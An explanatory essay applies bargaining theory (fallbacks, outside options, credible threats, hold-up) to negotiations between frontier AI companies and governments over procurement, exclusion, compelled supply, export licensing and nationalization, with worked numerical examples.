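# Fallback positions in bargaining between frontier AI companies and governments

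## What companies and governments can do when they fail to agree

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need things from governments, such as permission to sell, public contracts and the right to export. Governments want the companies to provide models for their armed forces and agencies, information about risks, and sometimes a share of the profits. Neither side can dictate terms, so they bargain, and what each can ask for depends partly on what it could do without a deal.

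Chip makers such as Nvidia and Intel also bargain with governments, because frontier models run on their products. Which part of government a company bargains with depends on the subject. Regulators bargain over market access and safety duties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Defense ministries bargain over permitted uses, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Export authorities decide which foreigners may have a chip or a model. Government ownership has recently become a subject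 too, and Deutscher (2026) reported on the possibility in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

### A strike and a resignation

The vocabulary here comes from the economics of bargaining, which a wage dispute can illustrate. Suppose each worker at a car factory does work worth $1,000 a week to the company. A worker who left could earn $400 a week elsewhere, and the company would net $200 a week from the job once it had found and trained a replacement. These are their fallbacks. Staying together brings in $400 a week more than the two fallbacks combined, and this difference is called the surplus. Any wage between $400 and $800 leaves both sides better off than parting would, so they bargain over where in that range to set it.

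A fallback is what a side gets, or can do, if there is no agreement. In a strike the workers stop work but keep their claim to the jobs, and the talks go on. They live on strike pay from the union, say $100 a week, while the company sells cars from its stock. What a side receives while the dispute goes on and a deal is still possible is its impasse payoff. Resigning is a different thing. The worker takes the $400 job, the company hires someone else, and there is nothing left to negotiate. What a side receives if it ends the talks for good and goes elsewhere is its outside option. (The literature has several names for the impasse payoff: the economist Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls it an "inside option", and others call it a disagreement payoff.)

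The distinction matters because a side can have a good outside option and gain nothing from it. Suppose the factory and its workers would settle on a wage of $500 a week. A worker with a $450 offer from another employer gains no leverage, since everyone can see that he would rather stay. A $550 offer would give him leverage, because the company would have to match it or lose him. In Muthoo's example, an employee earning £65,001 a year threatens to leave for a job paying £65,000, and the employer can safely refuse a raise. Economists call such a threat empty. In general, a threat is an announced move that would worsen the other side's fallback, often while also hurting the side that makes it. A threat is credible if the side making it would have both the power and the interest to carry it out.

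Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, use General Motors and the United Auto Workers to show the importance of fallback positions. The union saves up a strike fund and the company builds up inventory, each to lower its own cost of holding out. Neither seriously considers parting for good, because the workers would do better to accept a lower wage than to quit, and the company would do better to pay more than to replace them. Hall and Milgrom therefore predict that a law making it more expensive for GM to dismiss its workforce during a stoppage would not affect the wage, since nobody expected GM to do so anyway.

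Both sides can therefore improve what they would get in an impasse long before talks begin. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, a theoretical study of strikes, describes how a firm may stockpile thirty days of goods before a strike deadline, agree a mutual aid pact with its competitors or plan to hire replacement workers, while a union may arrange strike benefits from its national body. In AI, the closest equivalent to a stockpile is probably a second supplier whose systems a defense ministry has already cleared and installed in case it falls out with its first. Muthoo points out that these preparations cost money, so each side has to weigh that cost against the better deal it hopes for. Improving outside options is also risky, because if both sides do it well enough, no surplus is left to bargain over and they part.

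Hold-up occurs when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back. A union can do this to a carmaker that has just built a plant in a one-union town. A government can do it to an AI company with billions of dollars in data centers under its jurisdiction, and an AI company can do it to a ministry that has rebuilt its software around the company's model.

Talks can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Muthoo gives two main reasons. The first is that negotiators sometimes commit themselves publicly to a demand. Because backing down would then harm them, the commitment strengthens their position, as long as the other side has not done the same. If both sides have committed to incompatible demands, they can end in a stalemate that neither wanted. The second reason is private information. A seller who knows more than the buyer about the quality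 of the goods has reason to exaggerate it, so the buyer discounts the seller's claims and a good deal can fall through. AI developers are usually in the seller's position because they know more than governments about what their unreleased models can do.

### Seven moves

When talks go badly, a company's main options are to withhold a model, leave a market, or relocate. Governments can exclude a company from procurement by refusing to buy from it or to let contractors use its products. They can compel supply through a legal order that makes a company accept or prioritize a government contract. They can require or refuse an export license, which is the permission a company needs before a product, chip or model may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. They can also nationalize a company, transferring its ownership or control to the state. The speeds in the table are rough judgments,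 and a court or legislature can change any of them.

| Move | Whom it hurts | How fast | Way back | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold (company) | Users in that country or sector; the company's own sales | At once for a new model | Easy: release it later | Both sides' impasse payoffs |
| Exit (company) | Customers who built on the product; the company's revenue | Weeks to months, as contracts end | Possible, but customers may have switched | Puts both sides on their outside options |
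| Relocate (company) | The home government's tax base and legal reach; staff who cannot move | Years, because of data centers | Hard | The company's outside option, once the new site is ready |
| Exclude (government) | The company's public sales; agencies that used the product | Days to order, months to replace the product | Withdrawal or a court ruling; lost customers may stay away | The company's impasse payoff; its outside option too if private contractors must drop it |
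| Compel (government) | The company's other customers; its control over use | Days to weeks | The order can end, but past deliveries stand | Removes the company's option of refusing; lifts the government's fallback |
| License (government) | Foreign customers and foreign staff; overseas sales | At once | A license or a repeal; foreign buyers may have turned elsewhere | The company's impasse payoff; its outside option, by closing other markets |
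| Nationalize (government) | Owners; staff who then leave | Months or more, usually with new law | A sale back to private owners, slowly | The government's outside option: it no longer needs the owners' consent |

Withholding and exclusion are the options most like a strike, because both sides lose something every week and either can stop the loss by settling. But a missing product is not always a threat, since a company may hold a model back while its lawyers work through the rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research group GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent came late to the EU or never came, compared with 7 percent in the UK, and the main regulatory barrier was data-protection law, according to the summary in Figueiredo (2026). Withholding a model also does not always free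 a company from regulation, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, because the EU's AI Act may still cover models that are never released to the public.

Leaving a country's market or relocating is a credible fallback only if the company would really do it. A company that leaves one market loses its revenue there but keeps the rest. Relocating is much harder, because a frontier company depends on computing power that it cannot easily move. Austria would like to attract leading AI companies to the EU, but Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that legal stability can make up for America's advantage in computing power. Export rules can also block relocation, because a company may need its own government's permission to take its models and chips abroad.

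When a government excludes a company, the company can also lose other customers, including some that had no dispute with it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, in the Anthropic case, the supply chain risk designation let the government forbid contractors and subcontractors to use the company's products.

A government can sometimes compel a company to supply it, a power with no counterpart in an ordinary wage dispute unless a court orders the strikers back to work. The best-known American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which presidents have directed private companies to supply the military. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration invoked it to have General Motors make ventilators. The threat of an order may also influence a company without one being issued. *Did the Pentagon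 consider using the Defense Production Act*, an Attack of the Fanboy article relaying a Washington Post story that cites anonymous sources, reports that Pentagon leaders discussed the law as leverage over Nvidia's choice of chief executive. The Pentagon denies that the conversations took place.

Export licensing can take effect overnight, as it did in June 2026, when an order cut foreign nationals off from an Anthropic model, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. Nationalization is the slowest and most drastic of the government's moves. A majority stake would take control from the company, unlike the minority stakes Washington has been acquiring, such as the roughly 10 percent of Intel it bought in 2025, which leave the company in control, at least on paper. Cato Institute's *The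 Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* recounts that the Commerce Department reportedly asked for 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, which offered 9.9 percent and then turned the deal down.

### One government in several roles, and several governments at once

Unlike a car company and its union, an AI company and a government deal with each other in several roles. The government buys models for its army and civil service, regulates them because they can harm the public, and may own part of the company because it considers the technology strategic. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration was weighing a stake in Nvidia. It quotes Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, on what happens when "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams".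 Of the 41 deals in that headline, 15 had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced, according to Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*.

Because the government's roles overlap, a dispute with it in one role can hurt a company in another. The Commerce Department handles export licenses for commercial chips, and it was also behind the deals with 27 of the 41 companies. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin has asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. One role can also finance another. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) notes that much of the $8.9 billion that bought the government's Intel shares came from grants Intel had already been promised. A company that refuses a regulator's terms has to consider how the government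 might respond as a customer and shareholder. Improvised rules also make it hard for a company to work out its own fallback. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which AI executives called the administration's case-by-case controls more damaging than the formal rules proposed before them.

Parts of a government can work against each other. Courts overrule ministries, and an EU member state can try to attract companies that the European Commission is investigating. A threat from one office is weaker when another office can cancel it.

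Each side's outside option also depends on how many alternatives it has. A frontier company sells in dozens of countries, so if it loses one market it still has the others. A government can choose among several developers. When the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, 2026, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. None of those companies could expect its departure to leave Europe without AI suppliers.

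The symmetry is only partial, because the leading Western developers are American and Washington has jurisdiction over all of them. An American export order can change Europe's fallback without Europe having any part in the decision. Sevenard and Cook quote the Commission's worry that Europe will remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Europe can fine a developer or bar it from the market, but barring American models one after another would leave Europe with few good substitutes.

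### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

These disputes raise two questions. The first is whether a better fallback brings a company or a government a larger share of the surplus from AI, and if so, which kind of fallback does. The second is whether the contest speeds up development. A company might build faster because a more capable model would make the company harder to replace, or more slowly if it expects a government to take the proceeds once the money is spent.

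Bargaining theory predicts when each response to a failed negotiation will follow, and experiments can test those predictions. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the claim that an outside option affects the final deal only if a bargainer would actually take it. They found that this claim predicted outcomes better than the older convention of treating the outside option as the payoff from disagreement. Experimenters can control what each player stands to lose, which ministries are unlikely to disclose, but the players in an experiment do not face elections or shareholders.

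Case records involve real companies, orders and money, which laboratory experiments lack. But there are few of them, and most concern disputes that became public. A threat that worked in a private meeting may leave no record, and the Nvidia story shows how hard it is to establish even whether somebody made one. Statistics from older industries help make up for the small number of cases. Oil companies and governments have been renegotiating terms for decades, often after the wells were drilled, which is the plainest form of hold-up. However, an oil field cannot move, while an AI model can at least be copied, so the comparison needs checking at each step. The recent pace of AI development is the most direct evidence on the second question, but also the hardest to interpret, because investment, competition and government pressure have all increased together, and a faster release after a threat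 may have been coming anyway.

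## Bargaining theory: how a fallback affects each side's share

Suppose a frontier AI company and a defense ministry are negotiating a contract worth $100 million a month to them together. During the talks, the company sells the same computing power to private customers and makes $30 million a month. The ministry uses an older system worth $10 million a month to it. A deal would add $60 million a month to what they already have. If they split this surplus equally, each gains $30 million, so the company ends up with $60 million and the ministry with $40 million.

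The same sum works for any numbers. Let S be the total value of a deal, dF the company's fallback (F for firm) and dG the government's. Each side gets its own fallback plus half the surplus:

Company's share = dF + (S − dF − dG)/2 = (S + dF − dG)/2

Government's share = dG + (S − dF − dG)/2 = (S + dG − dF)/2

With S fixed, each side's share depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks. The company's share rises by fifty cents if its own fallback rises by a dollar or the government's falls by a dollar.

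The mathematician John Nash worked out a more general version of this rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The bargainers settle where the product of their gains over their fallbacks is largest. In the example, a company share of $60 million gives each side a gain of $30 million, for a product of 900, while a share of $70 million gives gains of $40 million and $20 million, for a product of 800. Nash's version also covers cases where an extra million matters more to one side. He assumed that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows exactly what it wants.

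Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey the reasons why negotiators might end up at this point. In Nash's own explanation, both sides write down a demand at the same moment. If the demands add up to no more than the deal is worth, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their fallbacks. Neither side is quite sure how much the deal is worth, so asking for another million brings a small gain and a small risk of losing everything above one's fallback. The side with more to lose has more reason to back off, and the demands stop moving only when both have the same amount to lose.

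Impatience also affects the split. If the two sides take turns making offers and each would rather have money now than later, a sensible offer gives the other side just enough that it would not gain by refusing and waiting for its own turn. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's fraction of the surplus equals the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so equally impatient sides get half each and a more patient side gets more. If the company discounts future money at 20 percent a year and the ministry at 10 percent, the company gets only a third of the $60 million surplus and ends up with $50 million, instead of the $60 million it would have with an equal split. A start-up about to run out of cash is impatient, as is a government that needs a result before an election.

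### Threats that hurt both sides

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the bargainers choose their fallbacks, which we have so far treated as fixed. Each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound by the announcement. They then bargain as before, and their fallbacks are what each would get if both announcements were carried out. Since the shares depend on the gap between the fallbacks, a threat increases a side's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the side making it.

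Suppose the ministry announces that, until the company signs, no defense contractor may use the company's products. Many of the company's private customers also work for the ministry, so the company's fallback drops from $30 million to $5 million. The ministry's own fallback drops from $10 million to nothing, because contractors were running its older system on the company's software. The surplus from a deal is now $95 million, and each side gets half of it, $47.5 million, on top of its fallback. The company's share falls from $60 million to $52.5 million, and the ministry's rises from $40 million to $47.5 million, even though the ministry has made its own fallback worse. The ministry's $7.5 million gain is half the difference between the $25 million the ban would cost the company and the $10 million it would cost the ministry. If the two sides settle, the ban never takes effect and neither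 side incurs those costs.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which two players look evenly matched but one has the stronger threat. The players can earn 3 in total by cooperating, and each can guarantee itself an average of at least zero by acting alone. But the first player has a move after which either he gains 2 and the second player gains 1, or he loses 1 and the second player loses 2. Either way, he finishes 1 ahead. Under Nash's rule, each player gets half the total, plus or minus half the lead that the first player can force, so the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1.

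Kohlberg and Neyman also calculate what a veto is worth. In their example, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions together are worth 42 percent. If either regulator's approval is enough, the two together are worth only about 8.5 percent, because neither can block production alone. Kohlberg and Neyman had corrupt officials in mind, but the calculation is the same for an agency that wants policy concessions in return for a license. It implies that an AI company gains a great deal from having a second agency or a court that can approve what the first has refused, and loses from any rule that requires an additional approval.

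A veto is also worth less when using it carries a penalty. If refusing approval for no good reason exposes the regulator to a penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output cuts the regulator's share from 25 percent to about 6 percent. A government that loses access to a leading model when it bans the developer faces this kind of penalty, even if no court rules against it.

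### When walking away gives no leverage

The ministry's gain of $7.5 million assumes that the company's $30 million a month and the ministry's $10 million are impasse payoffs, which each side receives while they bargain. Suppose instead that they are outside options, which each side can get only by giving up on the other for good. Then neither side gets anything while they bargain.

For a long time economists put outside options like these into Nash's formula as if they were impasse payoffs. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the right numbers to use depend on whether the bargainers want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. If the motive is impatience, and both sides are equally patient and earn nothing while they talk, the company and the ministry would each get $50 million. The company's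 threat to leave for $30 million doesn't change this, because the company does better by staying. After the ban, the company's outside option is $5 million and the ministry's is zero, but the split is still 50 to 50. The ministry's threat has gained it nothing and has left it worse off if the talks fail.

An outside option only sets a floor on a side's share, as with the factory worker's rival job offers. If another customer offered the company $55 million, the ministry would have to match it and would keep $45 million, but an offer of $49 million would change nothing. This outside option principle held up well in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues.

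The two rules can apply in the same negotiation. First, the sides split the surplus over their impasse payoffs, which gives the company $60 million and the ministry $40 million in the original example. Then each side compares its share with its outside option. If a rival developer would be worth $35 million a month to the ministry, the split stays the same. If the rival would be worth $45 million, the ministry gets $45 million and the company's share falls to $55 million. A second supplier therefore helps a government only if it comes close to the first in quality, unless the government is already using it during the dispute. In that case, every dollar the second supplier adds to the government's impasse payoff increases the government's share.

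Talks can also end because of an event that neither side controls, such as an election, a court ruling or a serious accident involving the model. What each side would get after such an event affects the bargain, even if neither would choose to leave. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues weight this payoff by the rate of such events divided by the sum of that rate and the side's discount rate. If talks collapse at a rate of 20 percent a year and the company discounts the future at 5 percent, the weight is 0.8. A company that would then be left with $30 million a month, and that earns nothing during the dispute, bargains as if its fallback were $24 million. The same $30 million gives the company no leverage if it could get the money only by walking out on a better deal. Because a company's position depends on how the talks might end, it is hard for an outsider to judge that position from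 the company's accounts.

### Which rule fits which move

The seven moves described earlier fall into two groups, depending on whether negotiation can continue after them. The split formula applies to withholding a model, excluding a company from procurement and refusing an export license, which, like a strike, leave room for a settlement. If withholding a model costs a company $8 million a month in lost sales and costs the country's government $20 million a month in lost tax and productivity, the company can expect to gain about $6 million a month by withholding it. If most of the harm falls on citizens whose complaints the government can ignore, the government's loss is smaller and so is the company's gain.

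Exit or relocation ends a company's talks with a government, so threatening either gives the company leverage only if it would be better off elsewhere than under the terms on offer. A company facing a safety rule that costs it 2 percent of its European revenue cannot credibly threaten to give up the other 98 percent, unless it fears that other countries would copy the rule. A new site abroad may also help the company if the site earns money before the talks end, because that income raises the company's impasse payoff, which is what it receives while there is no agreement.

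Compulsory supply and nationalization, the government's two strongest moves, also set a floor under its share. A government that can order a company to deliver has no reason to accept a voluntary deal worth less to it than the order. In the example, the ministry already gets $40 million a month by agreement. If an order would bring it only $35 million, after compensation, a court fight with the company and minimal effort from the engineers, the power to issue one makes no difference to the contract. If the order would bring it $50 million, the company can get at most the other $50 million. Nationalization works similarly, but its costs are probably much larger, since staff can resign and take their knowledge with them.

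Some moves can shift from one group to the other. For example, a ministry's exclusion of a company may start as a pause in purchases, but it becomes an exit once the ministry has retrained its staff on a rival's system. After that, the company's lost sales no longer put pressure on either side to reach a deal.

### Making a threat believable

If the talks in the example failed, carrying out its threat to ban contractors from using the company's products would cost the ministry $10 million a month. The ministry would have no reason to do so, except perhaps anger, and the company knows this. Nash's theory avoids this problem by assuming that threats are binding. According to Binmore and colleagues' survey, the results hold only if each side has committed itself to its threat in advance.

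*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) shows how a buyer can get a better price by giving up his freedom to pay more. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away instead, and the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling points out that the seller may be able to get around this by offering the third person a little money to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third person won't release the buyer.

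Governments have better ways to bind themselves than house buyers do. In Schelling's example, an American administration negotiates under a law that Congress will not meet in time to change. The other side can see that the administration has no authority to give way, while a president who is free to make any deal is easier to wear down. By the same reasoning, a ban on a developer is a stronger threat if a statute requires it than if a minister can lift it with a signature. A company can bind itself by publishing a policy against certain uses of its models, especially if dropping the policy would lead many of its engineers to resign.

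If both sides do this at the same time, they risk the stalemate described earlier, which Schelling illustrates with two binding final offers that cross in the mail. Dutta (2024) builds a formal model from Schelling's idea, in which a side can retreat from its demand but loses something by doing so. The bargainers either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible demands and reach agreement only after a delay, when one side concedes. So a dispute can drag on for months even if neither side has miscalculated or refuses to settle.

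A threat can also be too big to be believed. Schelling notes that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so its size would not matter if everyone believed it, but people do not believe a threat of long prison terms for overtime parking. People would probably not believe a government that threatened to nationalize a company over one contract clause either, while a threat to delay the company's next export license would be easier to believe. The threatened side can also act before the threat is made. A developer that has already published a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, can no longer be deterred from publishing them.

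Schelling also explains that the choice of subjects under negotiation affects which threats work. Two countries may be negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars when one threatens to raise an unrelated tariff. The threat works only if the other country's negotiators have the authority to discuss that tariff. A government that is a company's customer, regulator and licensing authority can make the same kind of threat by bringing a license into a contract dispute. The company would rather deal with separate offices that are not allowed to trade favors. However, linking subjects can also help both sides, because each can concede on one subject in exchange for a concession on another.

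### One company and many regulators

Threats are easier to believe when the same parties expect to meet again. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing Nash's threats is much less of a problem in a repeated relationship than in a single negotiation. If a ministry backs down once, the next company will be harder to frighten, so the ministry has a reason to go through with a ban even though it costs money today.

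Schelling discusses a union that bargains with many employers, each of which deals only with that union. The union can argue that a concession to one employer would weaken it with the others, and the employer has no such argument. A frontier company that sells in dozens of countries is in the union's position when it deals with one small regulator. Suppose the regulator wants a rule that would cost the company $5 million a month, and leaving the country would cost it $20 million a month. If only that country were at stake, the threat to leave would not be believable. If the company expects twelve other countries to demand the same rule once it gives in, conceding would cost $65 million a month, and the threat becomes believable.

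Large regulators can make the same argument, though. The European Commission applies one law to every provider of general-purpose models, so it can say that if it exempted one company, it would have to exempt them all. Washington is in a similar position with the few leading American developers. When both sides have other negotiations to protect, neither can easily give way, and a long stalemate becomes more likely.

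If the opening demands and the final terms both stay secret, the company cannot gain leverage by claiming that a concession would set a precedent, because nobody else can learn from it. A regulator that wants a concession therefore has reason to offer a confidential settlement. The regulator can also change what the two sides are bargaining over. Schelling mentions swapping a wage increase for fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an exact wage. In an AI dispute, a regulator might accept extra safety testing in place of a limit on use, so that the company can tell other governments that it never accepted the limit.

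### What each side does not know about the other

In all of these examples, both sides knew each other's fallbacks. In practice, a ministry can only guess how much private business a developer would keep after a ban. Suppose the deal is again worth $100 million a month and the ministry's fallback is $10 million. The company's fallback is either $30 million or $70 million, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The ministry can make one final offer. If it offers $70 million, the company accepts either way and the ministry keeps $30 million. If it offers just over $30 million, the company accepts half the time. The ministry then gets almost $70 million if the company accepts and $10 million if it refuses, an average of about $40 million. The ministry therefore makes the lower offer, and half the time the talks fail, although a deal would have been worth $20 million a month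 more than the two fallbacks combined.

A company with a strong fallback wants to prove it, but a company with a weak one has every reason to make the same claim. Schelling's remedy is evidence that is hard to fake, such as accounts audited by a reputable firm. A company can also prove its strength by waiting, since one with plenty of other customers can hold out longer than one without. Some of the delay in real disputes may therefore happen because the two sides are finding out who is bluffing. Better procedures can reduce delays and missed deals but cannot always prevent them. Economists have proved that when the two sides are unsure whether a deal would benefit them both, no set of bargaining rules guarantees that they will make every worthwhile deal, unless an outsider subsidizes them.

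Private information can make an outside option harmful to the side that has it. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) studies a seller who can break off talks and sell on the open market. A buyer who does not value the goods much can show this by delaying his response. This is harder to do if the seller might leave in the meantime, and the seller may end up with less than without the open market. So a developer with other customers does not always get better terms from a government whose budget it cannot see.

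### How much depends on the rules

Small changes to the rules of bargaining can produce very different results. If delay costs each side a fixed sum per month, rather than shrinking the value of the whole deal, the side that makes the first offer takes the entire surplus if its monthly cost is even slightly lower than the other's, and almost nothing if its cost is slightly higher. The outside option principle also depends on the rules. In the standard version, a side can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer. If a side can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its own offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, it can present that offer as final. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them the other side believes the threat and gives in. Binmore and colleagues describe these results in their survey, and they found it worrying that another well-known theory reached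 very different conclusions about outside options. An order that a government can issue minutes after a refusal may be closer to the telephone case than to the standard one.

Adding a third party makes the outcome harder to predict. When three sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and all three must agree, every possible division can be an equilibrium if the players are reasonably patient. In an equilibrium, no one would gain by departing from the division alone. Talks about a frontier model could easily involve a company, Washington and Brussels, and then theory alone cannot predict who gets what. Ray and Vohra (2024) study cases in which some of the parties could strike a deal without the others. They find that such a side deal limits the outcome but does not enter the formula the way a fallback does, which is close to the outside option principle. If Washington and a developer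 could do without Brussels, Brussels has to leave them at least as much as they could get together, but it need not leave them anything more.

Each side's conduct during the dispute can also matter more than the simple formula allows. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that the classic theories ignore any relationship the bargainers have apart from the bargain itself. The paper combines alternating offers with a repeated game, in which the two sides keep making choices that affect each other until they agree. For example, a union can work slowly without striking, and an agency can delay a company's paperwork without refusing it. The impasse payoff then depends on how each side behaves from month to month, so it can't be calculated from their finances before the talks begin.

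All of these theories assume that the value to be divided already exists. In the example, it was $100 million a month, and threats only moved money from one side to the other. But a company has to spend billions on chips and research before it has a model to negotiate over, and how much it spends depends partly on how much of the return it expects to keep.

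## Investment theory: when fallbacks reward faster capability building

Before the company in the example talks to the ministry, it can train a better model. Suppose the extra chips and research would cost it $12 million a month over the life of the model, and would raise the value of a deal from $100 million to $110 million a month. Between them the two sides would lose $2 million a month, so a single owner of both would not go ahead. The company might, because it looks only at its own share, (S + dF − dG)/2:

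Company's return = (change in S + change in dF − change in dG)/2

If the investment changes only S, the company pays the whole cost and gets half the gain. But a better model can also change the fallbacks. If dF minus dG rises by more than S does, the company gains more than the two sides gain together, so it has reason to invest more than the joint gain justifies.

Suppose first that the new model makes the company hard to replace. Private customers pay more for it, so the company's fallback rises from $30 million to $40 million. The ministry's fallback drops from $10 million to $2 million, because the contractors who kept its older system running have moved to the new model. The company's share rises from $60 million to $74 million. This $14 million gain exceeds the $12 million cost of building the model, so the company builds it.

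Now suppose the ministry can seize the model if the talks fail. Private customers are wary of a product the ministry might seize, so the company's fallback rises by only $2 million. The ministry's fallback rises by $6 million because it could run the seized model itself, though less well than the company. The company's return is $3 million, so it doesn't build.

Finally, suppose the fallbacks are outside options and neither is good enough to affect the split. The two sides then divide the deal evenly, so the company's half rises from $50 million to $55 million, and that $5 million gain doesn't cover the cost either.

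| Effect of the new model ($ million a month) | Change in S | Change in dF | Change in dG | Company's return | Company, after the cost of 12 | Ministry | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company becomes hard to replace | +10 | +10 | −8 | 14 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| State can seize the model | +10 | +2 | +6 | 3 | −9 | +7 | −2 |
| Outside options that don't bind | +10 | no effect on the split | no effect on the split | 5 | −7 | +5 | −2 |

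Refusing to build is the right decision for the two sides together if the model costs $12 million, but the wrong one if it costs $8 million, because the model would then bring them $2 million more than it cost. The company would still refuse in the last two cases, so the same formula can produce too much building or too little.

A better model is usually worth at least as much to the company with a deal as without one, so dF seldom rises by more than S. Overbuilding therefore usually requires a fall in the government's fallback. If the ministry had kept its older system working at $10 million a month, the company's return in the first case would have been $10 million, and it would not have built. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, recommends that governments practice switching their security-critical systems from frontier models to open-weight models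 (which anyone can download and run) hosted on computers in their own country. The recommendation is meant to keep services running, but it would also help limit overbuilding. A government that could make the switch would lose only some of its capability in a dispute, so companies would have less reason to build for leverage.

### Hold-up

The two cases of too little building are versions of the hold-up problem. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the modern theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. They assumed that courts cannot verify how much someone has invested in a relationship, so contracts cannot specify it, and the parties bargain again after investing. Whoever owns the assets does better in that bargaining and so has more reason to invest.

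*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) reworks an example of Hart and Moore's, in which a skipper and a chef offer a luxury cruise. The skipper can study charts at a cost of 11, which raises the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. If the two part ways, whoever owns the yacht can still run an inferior cruise. A skipper who owns the yacht would earn 60 alone if he had studied the charts and 50 if not, while the chef would earn 20. They split the surplus over these fallbacks equally, so the skipper gets 70 if he has studied and 55 if not, and the gain of 15 covers his cost. If the chef owns the yacht, she would earn 50 alone and he would earn 20. Studying then raises his share only from 25 to 35, a gain of 10 that doesn't cover his cost, so he doesn't study.

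The result reverses if the fallbacks are outside options. If the skipper owns the yacht, he could earn more by leaving than half the cruise's revenue, so the chef has to match what he could earn alone. That is 60 if he has studied the charts and 50 if he hasn't, and the gain of 10 is too little to make studying worthwhile. If the chef owns the yacht, she has to get her 50 and he keeps the rest, which is 50 if he has studied and 30 if he hasn't. He gains 20 from studying, so he does it. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, found that the original theory holds when people can earn money elsewhere while they negotiate, but that outcomes are very different when taking another job ends the talks. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, likewise found that losing an asset may increase the loser's incentive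 to invest.

During a dispute, an AI company is often closer to the first situation, because it can keep selling to private customers. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, government agency contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. Better models would therefore raise Anthropic's fallback in a procurement dispute by almost as much as they raise its revenue. The government can weaken that fallback, though. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers to make sure it complied.

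In a third version of the yacht example, which resembles a takeover, the skipper also improves the yacht's keel so that it can enter more ports. His total cost is now 16, and the better keel is worth 10 to whoever has the yacht after a split. If the chef owns the yacht, his work raises her outside option from 50 to 60 and his share rises by only 10, so he doesn't invest. If he owns it, his outside option rises from 50 to 70, so he invests. Even under the outside option principle, people are reluctant to improve something that the other side would keep. *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* (De Meza and Lockwood, 2004) observes that non-owners' investments may lose value in a breakup, but that the owner seldom loses them entirely.

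A government could take over an AI company's model weights and data centers, but engineers who resign take their knowledge with them. A company that fears seizure therefore has some reason to invest more in staff and less in things the state could keep.

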